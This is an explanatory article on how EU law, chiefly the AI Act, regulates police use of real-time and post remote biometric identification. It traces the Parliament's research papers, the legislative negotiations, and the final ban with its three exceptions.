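# Facial recognition and remote biometric identification in EU law: the European Parliamentary Research Service's analyses and the AI Act's rules

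## What the Parliament's researchers said about facial recognition in 2021

Facial recognition software compares digital images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, border guards use it to check passports, and police forces use it to look for suspects. A police force that connects it to cameras in a street or station can learn who is walking past without stopping anyone. The European Union regulates that practice mainly through the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted in 2024. The Act forbids police from identifying people live and at a distance in public places by their faces or other bodily traits, but each EU Member State may permit three exceptions.

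Members of the Parliament working on the proposal could turn to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. Its analysts follow large bills in briefings that they update at key stages, and they publish longer papers on single questions. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), an EPRS briefing on the finished law, carries the standard disclaimer that it is background material for members and staff, that its author alone is responsible for its content, and that no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament. The Parliament takes its positions by vote, and EPRS works for every political group, so its analysts have to describe disputes without settling them.

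### From a face to a match

Before a system can recognise anyone, an operator has to enrol that person. The software finds the face in a photograph, measures its features and turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a template. According to eucrim's *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, a summary of research for a different department of the Parliament, the main ethical issue of biometric identification arises during enrolment, because this step converts a person's unique physical features into data.

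When a camera later captures a face, the software makes a new template and calculates how similar it is to the stored one. The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match. The result is therefore a probability. A low threshold flags more innocent people, and a high one misses more of the people the operator is looking for. If a system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, police at a station with 100,000 travellers a day would receive about a hundred false alerts daily, even if no wanted person came through.

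EU lawmakers distinguish uses of facial recognition by what the operator wants to find out. Verification (one-to-one) checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing their biometric data with their own stored record, as a phone does when its owner looks at the screen. Identification (one-to-many) compares an unknown face with many stored records to find a match, as when a football club checks arriving fans against a list of banned supporters. Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups, such as by age or ethnicity, and need not establish who they are. For example, an advertising screen might guess a shopper's age and change the advert.

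Remote biometric identification (RBI) identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, as when cameras at a station entrance alert officers to a suspect who is still in the building. Post RBI happens later, using recorded material, as when a detective takes footage of last week's shop robbery and checks the robber's face against a database of police photographs. The rules on real-time use apply in publicly accessible spaces, which are physical places, publicly or privately owned, that are open to an undetermined number of people, even if they must buy a ticket first.

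Real-time facial recognition was still rare in Europe when the debate began. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) noted in *Facial recognition technology* (2019) that few national police forces used it, though several were testing it. Accuracy had risen considerably within a few years, which FRA linked to the new interest among public authorities and businesses.

### The law in force, and its gaps

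In September 2021, Madiega and Mildebrath surveyed the legal position in *Regulating facial recognition in the EU*, an in-depth analysis. They accept that facial recognition has benefits for public safety and security, but they also find it pervasive, intrusive and prone to error, which raises concerns about privacy, data protection and discrimination against certain parts of the population. Better accuracy would address only some of these concerns, because even a system that never made a mistake would let its operator follow everyone who passed the camera.

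Four bodies of EU law already applied to facial recognition. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data and equality. Its Article 52 allows public authorities to limit those rights only if the limit has a legal basis, is proportionate to a legitimate aim and preserves the essence of the right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs companies and most public bodies. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data in principle but allows it in specific circumstances, such as with explicit consent, according to *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

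Personal data in policing and criminal justice falls under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which each Member State implements through its own legislation. Article 10 allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards, and in most cases only where EU or national law authorises it. EU non-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment in fields such as employment and access to services, including through practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group.

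None of these laws contains a rule written for facial recognition. A police force that wanted to put cameras in a square had to argue that its plan was "strictly necessary", and anyone who objected had to argue that it was not. Both had to rely on general wording and on a national statute that might differ from the neighbouring country's. Madiega and Mildebrath report that various actors doubted whether this framework worked. They conclude that legal uncertainties and complexities would remain even if courts read the existing laws broadly to close the gaps in protection. Courts also rule on individual cases, usually after a deployment has taken place, so case law would have been a slow way to settle what police may do.

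### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices and allowed high-risk systems if they met requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. It placed facial recognition at several risk levels, depending on who used it and for what.

| Use | Treatment in the April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Real-time RBI by police in publicly accessible spaces | Ban, with three exceptions that each Member State could choose to permit |
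| All other real-time RBI, and all post RBI, including by police | High-risk system, with a conformity assessment before it reaches the market |
| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform the people exposed to it, except where the law permits its use to detect or investigate crime |
| Verification, such as unlocking a phone | No place on the list of high-risk uses |

The police ban had exceptions for three purposes. Police could use the technology to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to detect, locate, identify or prosecute a person suspected of an offence listed in the European Arrest Warrant Framework Decision, the 2002 measure under which Member States surrender suspects to one another. The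 offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

That last exception was the widest. The arrest warrant list has 32 categories of offence, including fraud, corruption and forgery as well as murder, terrorism and human trafficking. The sentence threshold refers to the maximum penalty in national law, not the sentence a court would probably impose, so a fairly ordinary fraud could qualify. The draft did require police to weigh the seriousness of the harm they wanted to prevent against the consequences for everyone the cameras would capture, and to limit the time, area and persons sought for each use.

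Each individual use also needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In a "duly justified situation of urgency", as the World Economic Forum (2021) quotes the draft, police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The exceptions applied only in Member States that passed a national law permitting real-time RBI for some or all of the three purposes. In the others, the ban was complete. The proposal would thus have allowed national rules to differ within a common EU limit.

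Most of the draft rested on the EU's power to regulate the single market. *Facial Recognition Related Provisions in EC Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a collection of extracts from the proposal, includes the Commission's explanation that the limits on police use rested instead on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU legislate on data protection. The Commission meant these limits to take precedence over the Law Enforcement Directive's general rule on biometric data wherever the two overlapped.

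Outside policing, the draft was much more permissive. Madiega and Mildebrath point out that it allowed facial recognition for border control, in marketplaces, on public transport and even in schools, once the system had passed a conformity assessment and met certain safety requirements. A shopping centre could therefore seek to run the same live search that the draft prohibited for police, provided it also complied with the GDPR. Borders were already a major area of use. In July, Dumbrava (2021) surveyed the EU's initiatives there in the EPRS paper *Artificial intelligence at EU borders*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) noted in its summary of the paper that the EU's central databases for borders and security increasingly use biometric technology for both verification and identification.

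### Objections to the draft

Under the draft, providers of most high-risk systems could carry out the conformity assessment themselves. RBI was meant to face a stricter test, and European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021) explains that an outside body would have to examine each system before it reached the market. This requirement had a weakness, because once the European standardisation organisations had written harmonised standards, which are technical specifications, a provider that fully complied with them could assess its system internally instead.

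One of the main criticisms that Madiega and Mildebrath record is that the draft AI Act would create a system of standardisation and self-regulation without proper public oversight. Madiega later recorded related objections from the legal scholars Martin Ebers and colleagues that the standardisation bodies are private organisations, that civil society groups cannot influence their work, and that no court could review the standards once adopted. They also noted that people harmed by a system would have no right under the draft to complain to the supervising authority or to sue.

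Critics also criticised the draft's distinction between identification and categorisation. The draft treated categorisation as low-risk, apparently because it need not reveal anyone's name. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects in *Containing the canary in the AI coalmine* that this disparity ignores the range of harms that categorisation can cause. The objection seems right for at least some uses. A guard who receives an alert that a visitor belongs to a certain ethnic group can discriminate without knowing who the visitor is.

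Madiega and Mildebrath also report a complaint about the leeway given to Member States, and some of the critics they cite wanted an outright ban. The EU's two data protection bodies had already called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. According to Madiega, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted the prohibition to cover private companies too.

In the consultation before the proposal, by contrast, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had defended facial recognition in public spaces for important security reasons, under strict legal conditions. According to *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the legal journal eucrim, the draft's broad scope then worried the police community, and some Member States argued for a separate law on police use of AI. The national opt-in let these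 governments permit facial recognition while others kept a complete ban, which may be why it proved hard to remove.

### A study that went further

Outside academics writing for the same department gave members more radical options than Madiega and Mildebrath, who mostly reported what others wanted. *Person identification, human rights and ethical principles* (González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters, 2021) examined the Commission's treatment of RBI, categorisation and emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from a face or voice). The 68-page study was written for the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which commissions research on new technologies.

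According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Parliament's researchers offered several options. One was to explicitly ban certain uses of live facial recognition and write safeguards for the remaining real-time uses into EU law itself. They also proposed regulating remote biometric identification after the event in the same way as real-time identification, banning AI systems that assign people to categories amounting to sensitive data, and improving the procedure for classifying new systems as high-risk.

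The option on post RBI challenged the structure of the Commission's draft most directly. The draft assumed that delay makes identification less dangerous, and that assumption has some merit. A detective with a recording of one robbery has one face to identify and time to check a doubtful match and ask a judge, while a live system scans every passer-by and may send officers after the wrong person within minutes. But delay does not protect people whose faces are already in archived footage. Police who wanted to know who attended a demonstration could run the whole crowd through a database the following morning and get the same information as from a live system. People who expect this may stay at home in either case. The detective's search differs from the search of the crowd in how many people it covers and whether a suspicion came first, and the real-time/post distinction captures neither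 difference very well.

In the abstract, which their research group, LSTS, published as *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA*, the academics also argue more generally that EU law on biometric data focuses on identification. They say it therefore leaves out many current and expected techniques that never identify anyone but seriously affect fundamental rights and democracy. For example, the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. A camera that reads a passer-by's mood and discards the image may fall outside that protection.

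### What EPRS has recorded since

Madiega updated the briefing on the AI Act in September 2024, after the law had entered into force. Madiega describes facial recognition as one of the most contentious issues in the debate over the draft, and notes that the final text prohibits more practices than the Commission had proposed. The ban on real-time RBI still covers only law enforcement and still has exceptions. On categorisation, the Act moved some way towards what González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters had suggested. It prohibits systems that infer race, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and certain other traits from biometric data, apart from lawful labelling or filtering for law enforcement. It also prohibits using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage.

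Civil society groups and the data protection authorities were asking for similar things at the same time, so this does not show that the research changed the law. In the Parliament's public file on the Act, Madiega (2024) lists the 2021 analysis as further reading. That is evidence that members could easily find the analysis, but little evidence that it influenced them.

Concerns about national leeway also remained after the negotiations. Among the reactions to the final text, Madiega cites the law professor Philipp Hacker, who welcomed the Act but wanted European supervision and monitoring of remote biometric identification because some Member States might otherwise circumvent the rules.

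The most recent EPRS papers concern the timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Niestadt (2026) sets out the main changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and none of them affects the ban on real-time RBI by police. One does affect other kinds of facial recognition, because the Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, due to apply from 2 August 2026, until standards and other compliance tools were ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest to the group of systems that includes biometric identification outside the ban. Industry groups supported a delay and the consumer organisation BEUC opposed it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that negotiators reached a deal on the package on 7 May 2026 and that the Parliament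 approved it on 16 June.

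## How Parliament sought a full ban and what it conceded

In January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) adopted a resolution on the military and civil uses of AI. The vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, an official summary. On facial recognition, the resolution only invited the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium lasting until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights and strict safeguards against misuse were in place. The Commission's draft in April did not include a moratorium, but it banned live police use with three exceptions.

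Regulators made the first detailed case for going further. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (June 2021) called for a general ban on AI that automatically recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. The ban would have covered faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and typing patterns.

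The two bodies objected to each of the Commission's distinctions and exceptions. They found it unclear what counted as a "significant delay", and pointed out that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, so a short wait protects nobody. They thought a search by a private security firm would threaten privacy just as much as the same search by the police. They expected that, under the exceptions, there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. They added that data protection law covers everyone the cameras monitor, so police would have to justify processing the face of every traveller in a station to find a few people.

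Such opinions are not binding, but this one gave supporters of a ban in Parliament an official source for an argument that campaigners had been making.

### The resolution of October 2021

On 6 October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a second resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Like the first, it had no legal force. It made several demands of differing strength, which press reports often merged into one. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition*, for example, describes a vote to ban police facial recognition in public spaces.

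MEPs wanted a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, except victims of crime. It would last until standards fully respected fundamental rights, results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and empirical evidence showed that the technology was necessary and proportionate. The moratorium was broader than the Commission's ban because it also covered comparing a photograph with a database after the event, but weaker because it would end once these conditions were met. The condition about evidence might have been hard to meet, since police could not easily show that the systems worked without using them.

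MEPs wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of other human features, such as gait, voice, fingerprints and DNA, in publicly accessible spaces. Oddly, this was stricter than their demand on facial recognition, which they wanted only to suspend.

MEPs also called for a ban on police use of private face databases. They had in mind Clearview AI, an American company that had collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites. In a separate paragraph, MEPs asked the Commission to ban any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, and to stop funding research likely to have that result. This paragraph comes closest to the "ban" in the headlines. But MEPs did not define mass surveillance, so a supporter of live facial recognition could argue that searching for one named suspect does not count.

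The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, tried to rewrite these passages. According to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*, one of its amendments would have replaced the moratorium with a call for better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. Another would have accepted AI-enabled mass surveillance where strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with prior judicial authorisation and limits of place and time. MEPs rejected both. According to Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, all but seven EPP members then voted against the resolution, while the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted for it unanimously. The Act adopted in 2024 nevertheless follows much the same design as the second of the EPP's amendments.

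### Anonymity, missing children and suspects

The case for a complete ban starts with the fact that a live system has to measure every face in a crowd and compare it with a watchlist, whereas an officer looking for a suspect ignores nearly everyone. In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), 53 organisations argued that such systems make anonymity in public impossible and undermine the freedoms of expression and assembly. Even without a false match, someone may stay away from a demonstration, a clinic or a meeting with a journalist because the cameras could identify them. During the 2021 debate, the Green group's Marcel Kolaja noted that two journalists had been murdered in the EU within a year and warned that facial recognition would give oligarchs more tools to persecute reporters.

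The second argument for a full ban is that exceptions affect people even when police do not use them. Police cannot scan a station for an abducted child unless the cameras, software and trained staff are already in place. Once a city has paid for these, officers have a reason to ask for more uses, and a later government can allow them just by changing the rules. Amnesty International UK went further in June 2023, when its adviser Mher Hakobyan said that no technical or other fix could make RBI compatible with human rights law.

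Supporters of exceptions could answer with cases in which a complete ban looks very hard to defend. Suppose someone has abducted a child, and police have a recent photograph and a good idea of which stations the abductor might use. The search is urgent, and live cameras can check far more faces than officers can. Travellers who do not match lose very little if the system deletes their facial template at once. A complete ban would forbid this search even if a judge, the parents and almost everyone passing the cameras approved of it. The same argument largely applies to searches for a terrorist whom police expect to attack within hours, or a murderer on the run.

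Ylva Johansson, then the Commissioner for home affairs, told MEPs in the 2021 debate that they did not have to choose between fundamental rights and protecting lives. She cited the quick capture of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, which she credited to AI technology. Her example supports the use of digital tools in policing, but has little bearing on live identification of crowds. Tom Vandenkendelaere of the EPP argued that calls for bans overlooked the difficulties of police work, and that lawmakers should write a strong legal framework for officers to use AI safely.

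The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. MEPs wrote in the October resolution that routine use can produce far more false alerts than correct ones, even with a small error rate. The American think tank ITIF (2021) replied to the resolution that the best systems were highly accurate on adults of all demographic groups and outperformed humans. Both claims can be true, because the police are not looking for nearly all of the people in a crowd.

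Opponents also doubted that the technology would help in the cases used to justify it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that an AI camera "will not detect radicalisation" and could not replace police funding or community workers. Her point is fair for preventing terrorism in general, because a camera can find only people already on a police list. It does not apply to the search for an abducted child, because the police already have an image of the child's face.

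Supporters of exceptions relied on judges, time limits and restricted areas to keep scanning limited. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP quoted in heise online's *AI Regulation*, replied that police are always looking for thousands of victims, threats and suspects, so the exceptions would justify permanent and widespread scanning. His objection seems strongest against the exception for suspects. A judge rules on one request at a time, and each may be proportionate even if together they keep the cameras running for most of the year. The objection is much weaker against searches for abducted children, which are rare and end when police find the child. A law could therefore allow searches for abducted children but not for suspects, though opponents would still object that the equipment has to be installed.

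### Renew changes its mind

Unlike the resolutions, Parliament's position on the AI Act would be its mandate for negotiating with the governments. Two committees prepared it, led by Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew. Benifei wanted a full ban, while Tudorache had at first seen a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing.

EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022) reports that 177 MEPs supported a stronger ban when MEPs on the committees tabled amendments in June 2022. EDRi was campaigning for this result, and its count includes MEPs whose groups or representatives signed for them. Twenty-four MEPs proposed to prohibit all RBI in publicly accessible spaces, live or recorded. Another 18 wanted to prohibit live use by everyone, without exceptions, but not use on recorded footage. Only three, all from the EPP,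 wanted to drop the prohibition and treat RBI as high-risk, while 14 accepted a ban in principle but wanted it to be less restrictive.

The 177 MEPs made up only a quarter of the chamber, so a majority for a ban depended heavily on Renew, the third-largest group. In September 2022 Tudorache said the mood had changed and most of the group now supported a ban. According to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, the group had looked more closely at exceptions for police and concluded that control and accountability would be very difficult. Even a liberal who accepts that some searches are justified can agree with this practical argument. With Renew's support, the Socialists and Greens expected to have a majority.

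By EDRi's account, Tudorache supported all of the campaign's main demands except the extension to recorded footage.

### The Council moves the other way

Meanwhile, the governments were widening the exceptions. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted their common position, published in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It kept the Commission's structure, including the choice for each Member State, and extended the ban to anyone acting on behalf of the police.

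Most of the other changes widened police powers. The Council dropped the Commission's requirement that a threat to life or physical safety be imminent, and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. For suspects, it kept the Commission's list of offences and added any other specific offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law, so a government could extend the list by raising the maximum sentence for an offence. Police could also search for convicted people who had yet to serve their sentence.

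The Council was somewhat stricter than the Commission on urgent cases. Under its text, officers who started using the system without authorisation had to request it without undue delay during use, and had to stop immediately if the judge or authority refused. Under the Commission's draft, they could have waited until after use to request authorisation.

The text also left some situations outside the ban. Prisons and border control areas did not count as publicly accessible, and the whole Act would not apply to national security. During an identity check, officers could identify someone who refused or was unable to give their name. heise online treats the identity-check rule as a further exception for surveillance, which seems too harsh, since the person is in front of the officer. The national security exclusion is more worrying, because governments have considerable freedom to decide what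 counts as national security.

The digital rights organisation CDT Europe (2023) read the Council's text as prohibiting only untargeted use. On this reading, police who scan a crowd for people on a list are conducting a targeted search, even though the software has to process every face. The data protection authorities had started from the opposite view, that scanning everyone in the crowd matters more than the fact that police are looking for particular people. Much of the disagreement between Parliament and the Council is about which of these should matter more.

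Not all governments had wanted this outcome. Germany's governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to oppose biometric surveillance in public, and civil society groups had reminded the government of this in November. The governments' ambassadors nevertheless agreed unanimously to send the text to ministers.

### The vote of June 2023

In May 2023 Parliament's committees agreed on a text that removed all exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification and applied it to everyone. The EPP had been part of that agreement, but before the final vote it proposed an amendment to allow real-time facial recognition in cases such as terrorist attacks or searches for missing people. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports strong resistance from liberal and progressive MEPs. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against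 biometric surveillance society* accuses the EPP of breaking its word on the basis of vague claims about public safety. The charge of vagueness is hard to sustain, since searching for a missing child is a specific purpose.

The amendment failed on 14 June 2023. MEPs then adopted the whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's online database of legislative files. With so few votes against, most of the EPP evidently did not see the ban as a reason to reject the Act.

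Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, explains that MEPs also prohibited post RBI, which identifies people from recorded footage, except by law enforcement prosecuting serious crimes after a judge had authorised it. A supermarket could not have used real-time or post RBI to identify its customers. The table compares the three negotiating texts with the result.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final outcome |
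|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound by the live ban | Police | Police and anyone acting for them | Everyone | Police and anyone acting for them |
| Real-time use in public | Ban with exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions |
| Exceptions | Victims of crime; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 32 categories of offence | Victims of crime; substantial threats, including to health and infrastructure; suspects in the 32 categories and other offences with long sentences | None | Three, with a shorter list of offences |
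| Post use | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, except for prosecuting serious crimes with judicial authorisation | High-risk, with extra conditions for police |

### What Parliament traded

Parliament and the Council settled the final text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which they must agree on the same wording and the Commission mediates. Both sides had reasons to compromise. Without a deal there would be no ban at all, and police would remain subject only to the general test of strict necessity in the Law Enforcement Directive. The European elections of June 2024 also set a deadline, because a new Parliament might not have had the same majority.

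By November 2023 the governments were pressing hard for their exceptions. In EDRi's *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), an opinion article from 22 November, campaigners warned that this pressure threatened the total ban Parliament had voted for. They feared a law that would let politicians claim to protect human rights while doing the opposite. They worried that a ban with detailed exceptions might serve as permission. A police force that had hesitated to use live facial recognition under the vague older rules could point to an EU law that set out the purposes and the procedure.

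Negotiators reached the deal late on 8 December 2023, after talks that had begun two days earlier. Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification. It also dropped its demand that the ban cover private companies and public bodies outside law enforcement, which remain subject to the GDPR and the rules for high-risk systems. Finally, it accepted that retrospective identification (post RBI) would be classed as high-risk rather than prohibited.

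In return for giving up a full ban, Parliament obtained narrower exceptions than the governments had wanted. The 32 categories of offence became 16, with a higher sentence threshold, and Member States could no longer add their own. The exception for victims now covers missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, instead of victims of crime in general. A threat to infrastructure no longer justifies live identification unless it also endangers life or physical safety or involves terrorism. Before police use live identification, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out in writing whom the system affects and what harm it may do. MEPs had demanded such assessments for all police AI in the October 2021 resolution.

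Parliament also secured prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed. The Act limits biometric categorisation and the scraping of faces from the internet, and it forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on scraping partly fulfils the 2021 demand about private databases, but it covers how companies build them, whereas MEPs had wanted to stop the police from using them. MEPs had also sought a permanent ban on recognising gait, voice and other features, but the Act treats these like faces, with the same exceptions.

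The compromise was a large retreat from Parliament's position of June 2023 on the issue that MEPs had made most prominent, but a considerable improvement on the Council's text. The EPP came closest to getting what it had asked for, since its failed amendments had called for limited exceptions under judicial control. In one respect the compromise reflects the strengths of the arguments fairly well, because it keeps the exception for finding an abducted child and shortens the list of offences for which suspects can be sought. But 16 categories of offence still cover many people at any given time, and the shorter list does not remove Breyer's objection.

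Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the Legislative Observatory. More MEPs voted for it than for the stricter text of June 2023, though they were voting on the whole law, not just facial recognition. The governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

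## How the final ban and its exceptions work

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using real-time RBI except where strictly necessary for one of three objectives. Paragraphs 2 to 7 add conditions for any permitted use. The fullest explanation of these rules is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle disputes about the Act's meaning, but they show how the Commission would apply the rules to dozens of cases.

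The ban covers only the use of live identification systems, so a company may sell one and a police force may buy and install it. The Commission gives the example of a city whose police put cameras capable of live facial recognition outside places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. Installing the cameras does not breach the Act, but using them to identify people indiscriminately would. A passer-by cannot tell from the street whether the software is running.

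### Four tests

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies to a use only if that use meets all four tests. A use that fails any of them may still be subject to data protection law and the rules for high-risk systems.

The ban applies only to systems that perform remote biometric identification (RBI), which means that the people they identify are not actively involved. According to the European Commission, people are actively involved only if they knowingly step in front of a sensor, so a sign about the cameras is not enough. Ceiling cameras in a metro station that compare passengers with a police list therefore perform RBI, but a ticket gate that opens when a passenger presents their face does not. The Commission also does not count the entrance system of a nuclear plant as remote if it refuses someone and then checks their face against a list of terrorists, even though the visitor stepped up only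 to be let in.

The ban also applies only to systems that work in real time, without a significant delay. The definition includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by building in a pause. If police software at a concert held each image for two minutes before searching the database, the audience would still be in the hall when the results arrived, and the ban would apply. If police searched the recording after the concert to identify someone who started a fight, they would be using post RBI, which the ban does not cover.

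The data protection authorities complained in 2021 that the meaning of "significant delay" was unclear. The Commission's rule of thumb is now that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. This works well for a concert but less well for a metro station, because passengers leave within minutes. A police force could argue that a ten-minute delay there is significant, even though officers at the next station could still stop the passenger. The wording on short delays probably rules out that argument, but a court would have to decide.

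The third test is that the place must be physical and open to the public, even if entry has conditions. A trade fair for visitors over 50 qualifies, but an office that admits only staff with a badge normally does not. One building can contain both kinds of space, such as an airport where the departure hall is open to the public but passport control is not. The ban does not cover police use of live identification in a chat room, because online spaces are not physical.

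Finally, the ban covers only use for law enforcement. The Act defines this as the work of law enforcement authorities, or of others on their behalf, to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences, including protecting the public from security threats. A shopping centre that runs live facial recognition for itself to spot known shoplifters is outside the ban. If the police entrust the centre with the same search, the ban applies, and none of the exceptions covers shoplifting. Customers undergo the same scan in both cases, which is why the data protection authorities had wanted one rule for everyone.

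The shop still has to comply with the GDPR, which narrows the gap that the ban leaves for private users. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not lawfully use live facial recognition against shoplifters, because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor a law allowing the processing for a substantial public interest. In France, a court found that a facial recognition trial at the entrances of two schools was neither necessary nor proportionate, since badges would have been enough.

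### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

1. A targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a threat of a terrorist attack that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
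3. Locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence in Annex II of the Act, in order to investigate or prosecute the offence or carry out a sentence. The offence must carry a maximum custodial sentence or detention order of at least four years in the country concerned.

The exception for missing people covers those who are not victims of a crime, but the search must still serve law enforcement. The European Commission points out that adults have a right to disappear, and that some countries treat the search for a vulnerable person as an administrative matter. If police there look for a confused pensioner and suspect no crime, the search falls outside the ban. They need a legal basis under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not require them to ask a judge for permission.

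Under the second exception, a terrorist attack need only be foreseeable, while other threats of violence must be imminent. The Commission's example of an imminent threat is a former student who plans a deadly attack on his old university, when the police know his target, his weapons and that he is about to act. For terrorism, the Commission requires concrete circumstances that point to an attack, so a raised national threat level would not be enough.

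Annex II lists 16 categories of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, kidnapping, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime. It leaves out fraud, corruption and forgery, which the Commission's draft had covered. Burglary is not on the list either, so in another of the Commission's examples, police investigating a series of burglaries cannot lawfully use live facial recognition, even with a facial composite of the suspect and a search limited to one neighbourhood for one weekend. National law defines each offence, according to recital 33 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*), so the same conduct may qualify in one country but not in another.

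Breyer's objection that there are always enough wanted people to keep the cameras running applies most strongly to the exception for suspects. The European Commission's reading of that exception would largely prevent such continuous use, provided that national judges and the Court of Justice follow it. Under this reading, police need information that connects a particular suspect to a particular place. They may not scan everyone entering a city festival against a list of people with outstanding warrants in the hope that some turn up, but they may be able to search for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there.

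### The conditions, applied to an abducted child

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears at 16:10 from a playground beside a railway station. A witness saw a man pull her towards the platforms. Her parents give the police a recent photograph, and the station's cameras can run facial recognition.

The police need a national law to use the system, because the AI Act does not itself give them that power. Under Article 5(5), the Member State must have a law that permits live identification for this objective and sets detailed rules on requests, authorisations, supervision and reporting. The government must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days of adopting it. If the girl's country has no such law, or has one that covers only terrorism, the police cannot use the system and no judge can authorise it. In this example, the law is assumed to cover abductions.

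Article 5(2) allows the system to be used only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The police may therefore load the girl's photograph, but not their whole database of wanted people. The European Commission interprets "confirm the identity" as including finding out where someone is. It also accepts that police may not know a target's name in advance. For example, if they have information about an attack planned by a terrorist group, they can search for its members using a database of the group. In the girl's case, the police have only a verbal description of the man. If recorded footage shows his face, they could also ask to search for him as a kidnapping suspect under the third exception.

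The police must weigh the harm they expect if they don't use the system against the consequences for everyone it affects. The girl is in grave danger, and the danger grows with every train that leaves, but the software would process the faces of thousands of commuters. The police also have to consider less intrusive options, such as sending officers to the platforms or holding the trains. These might be enough if only one train had left, but not if six had.

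Each use must be limited in time, place and person. The Commission says the area should not normally be an entire city, and the period cannot be open-ended. The police choose the station and the four stops that trains from it could have reached, and set an end time of midnight.

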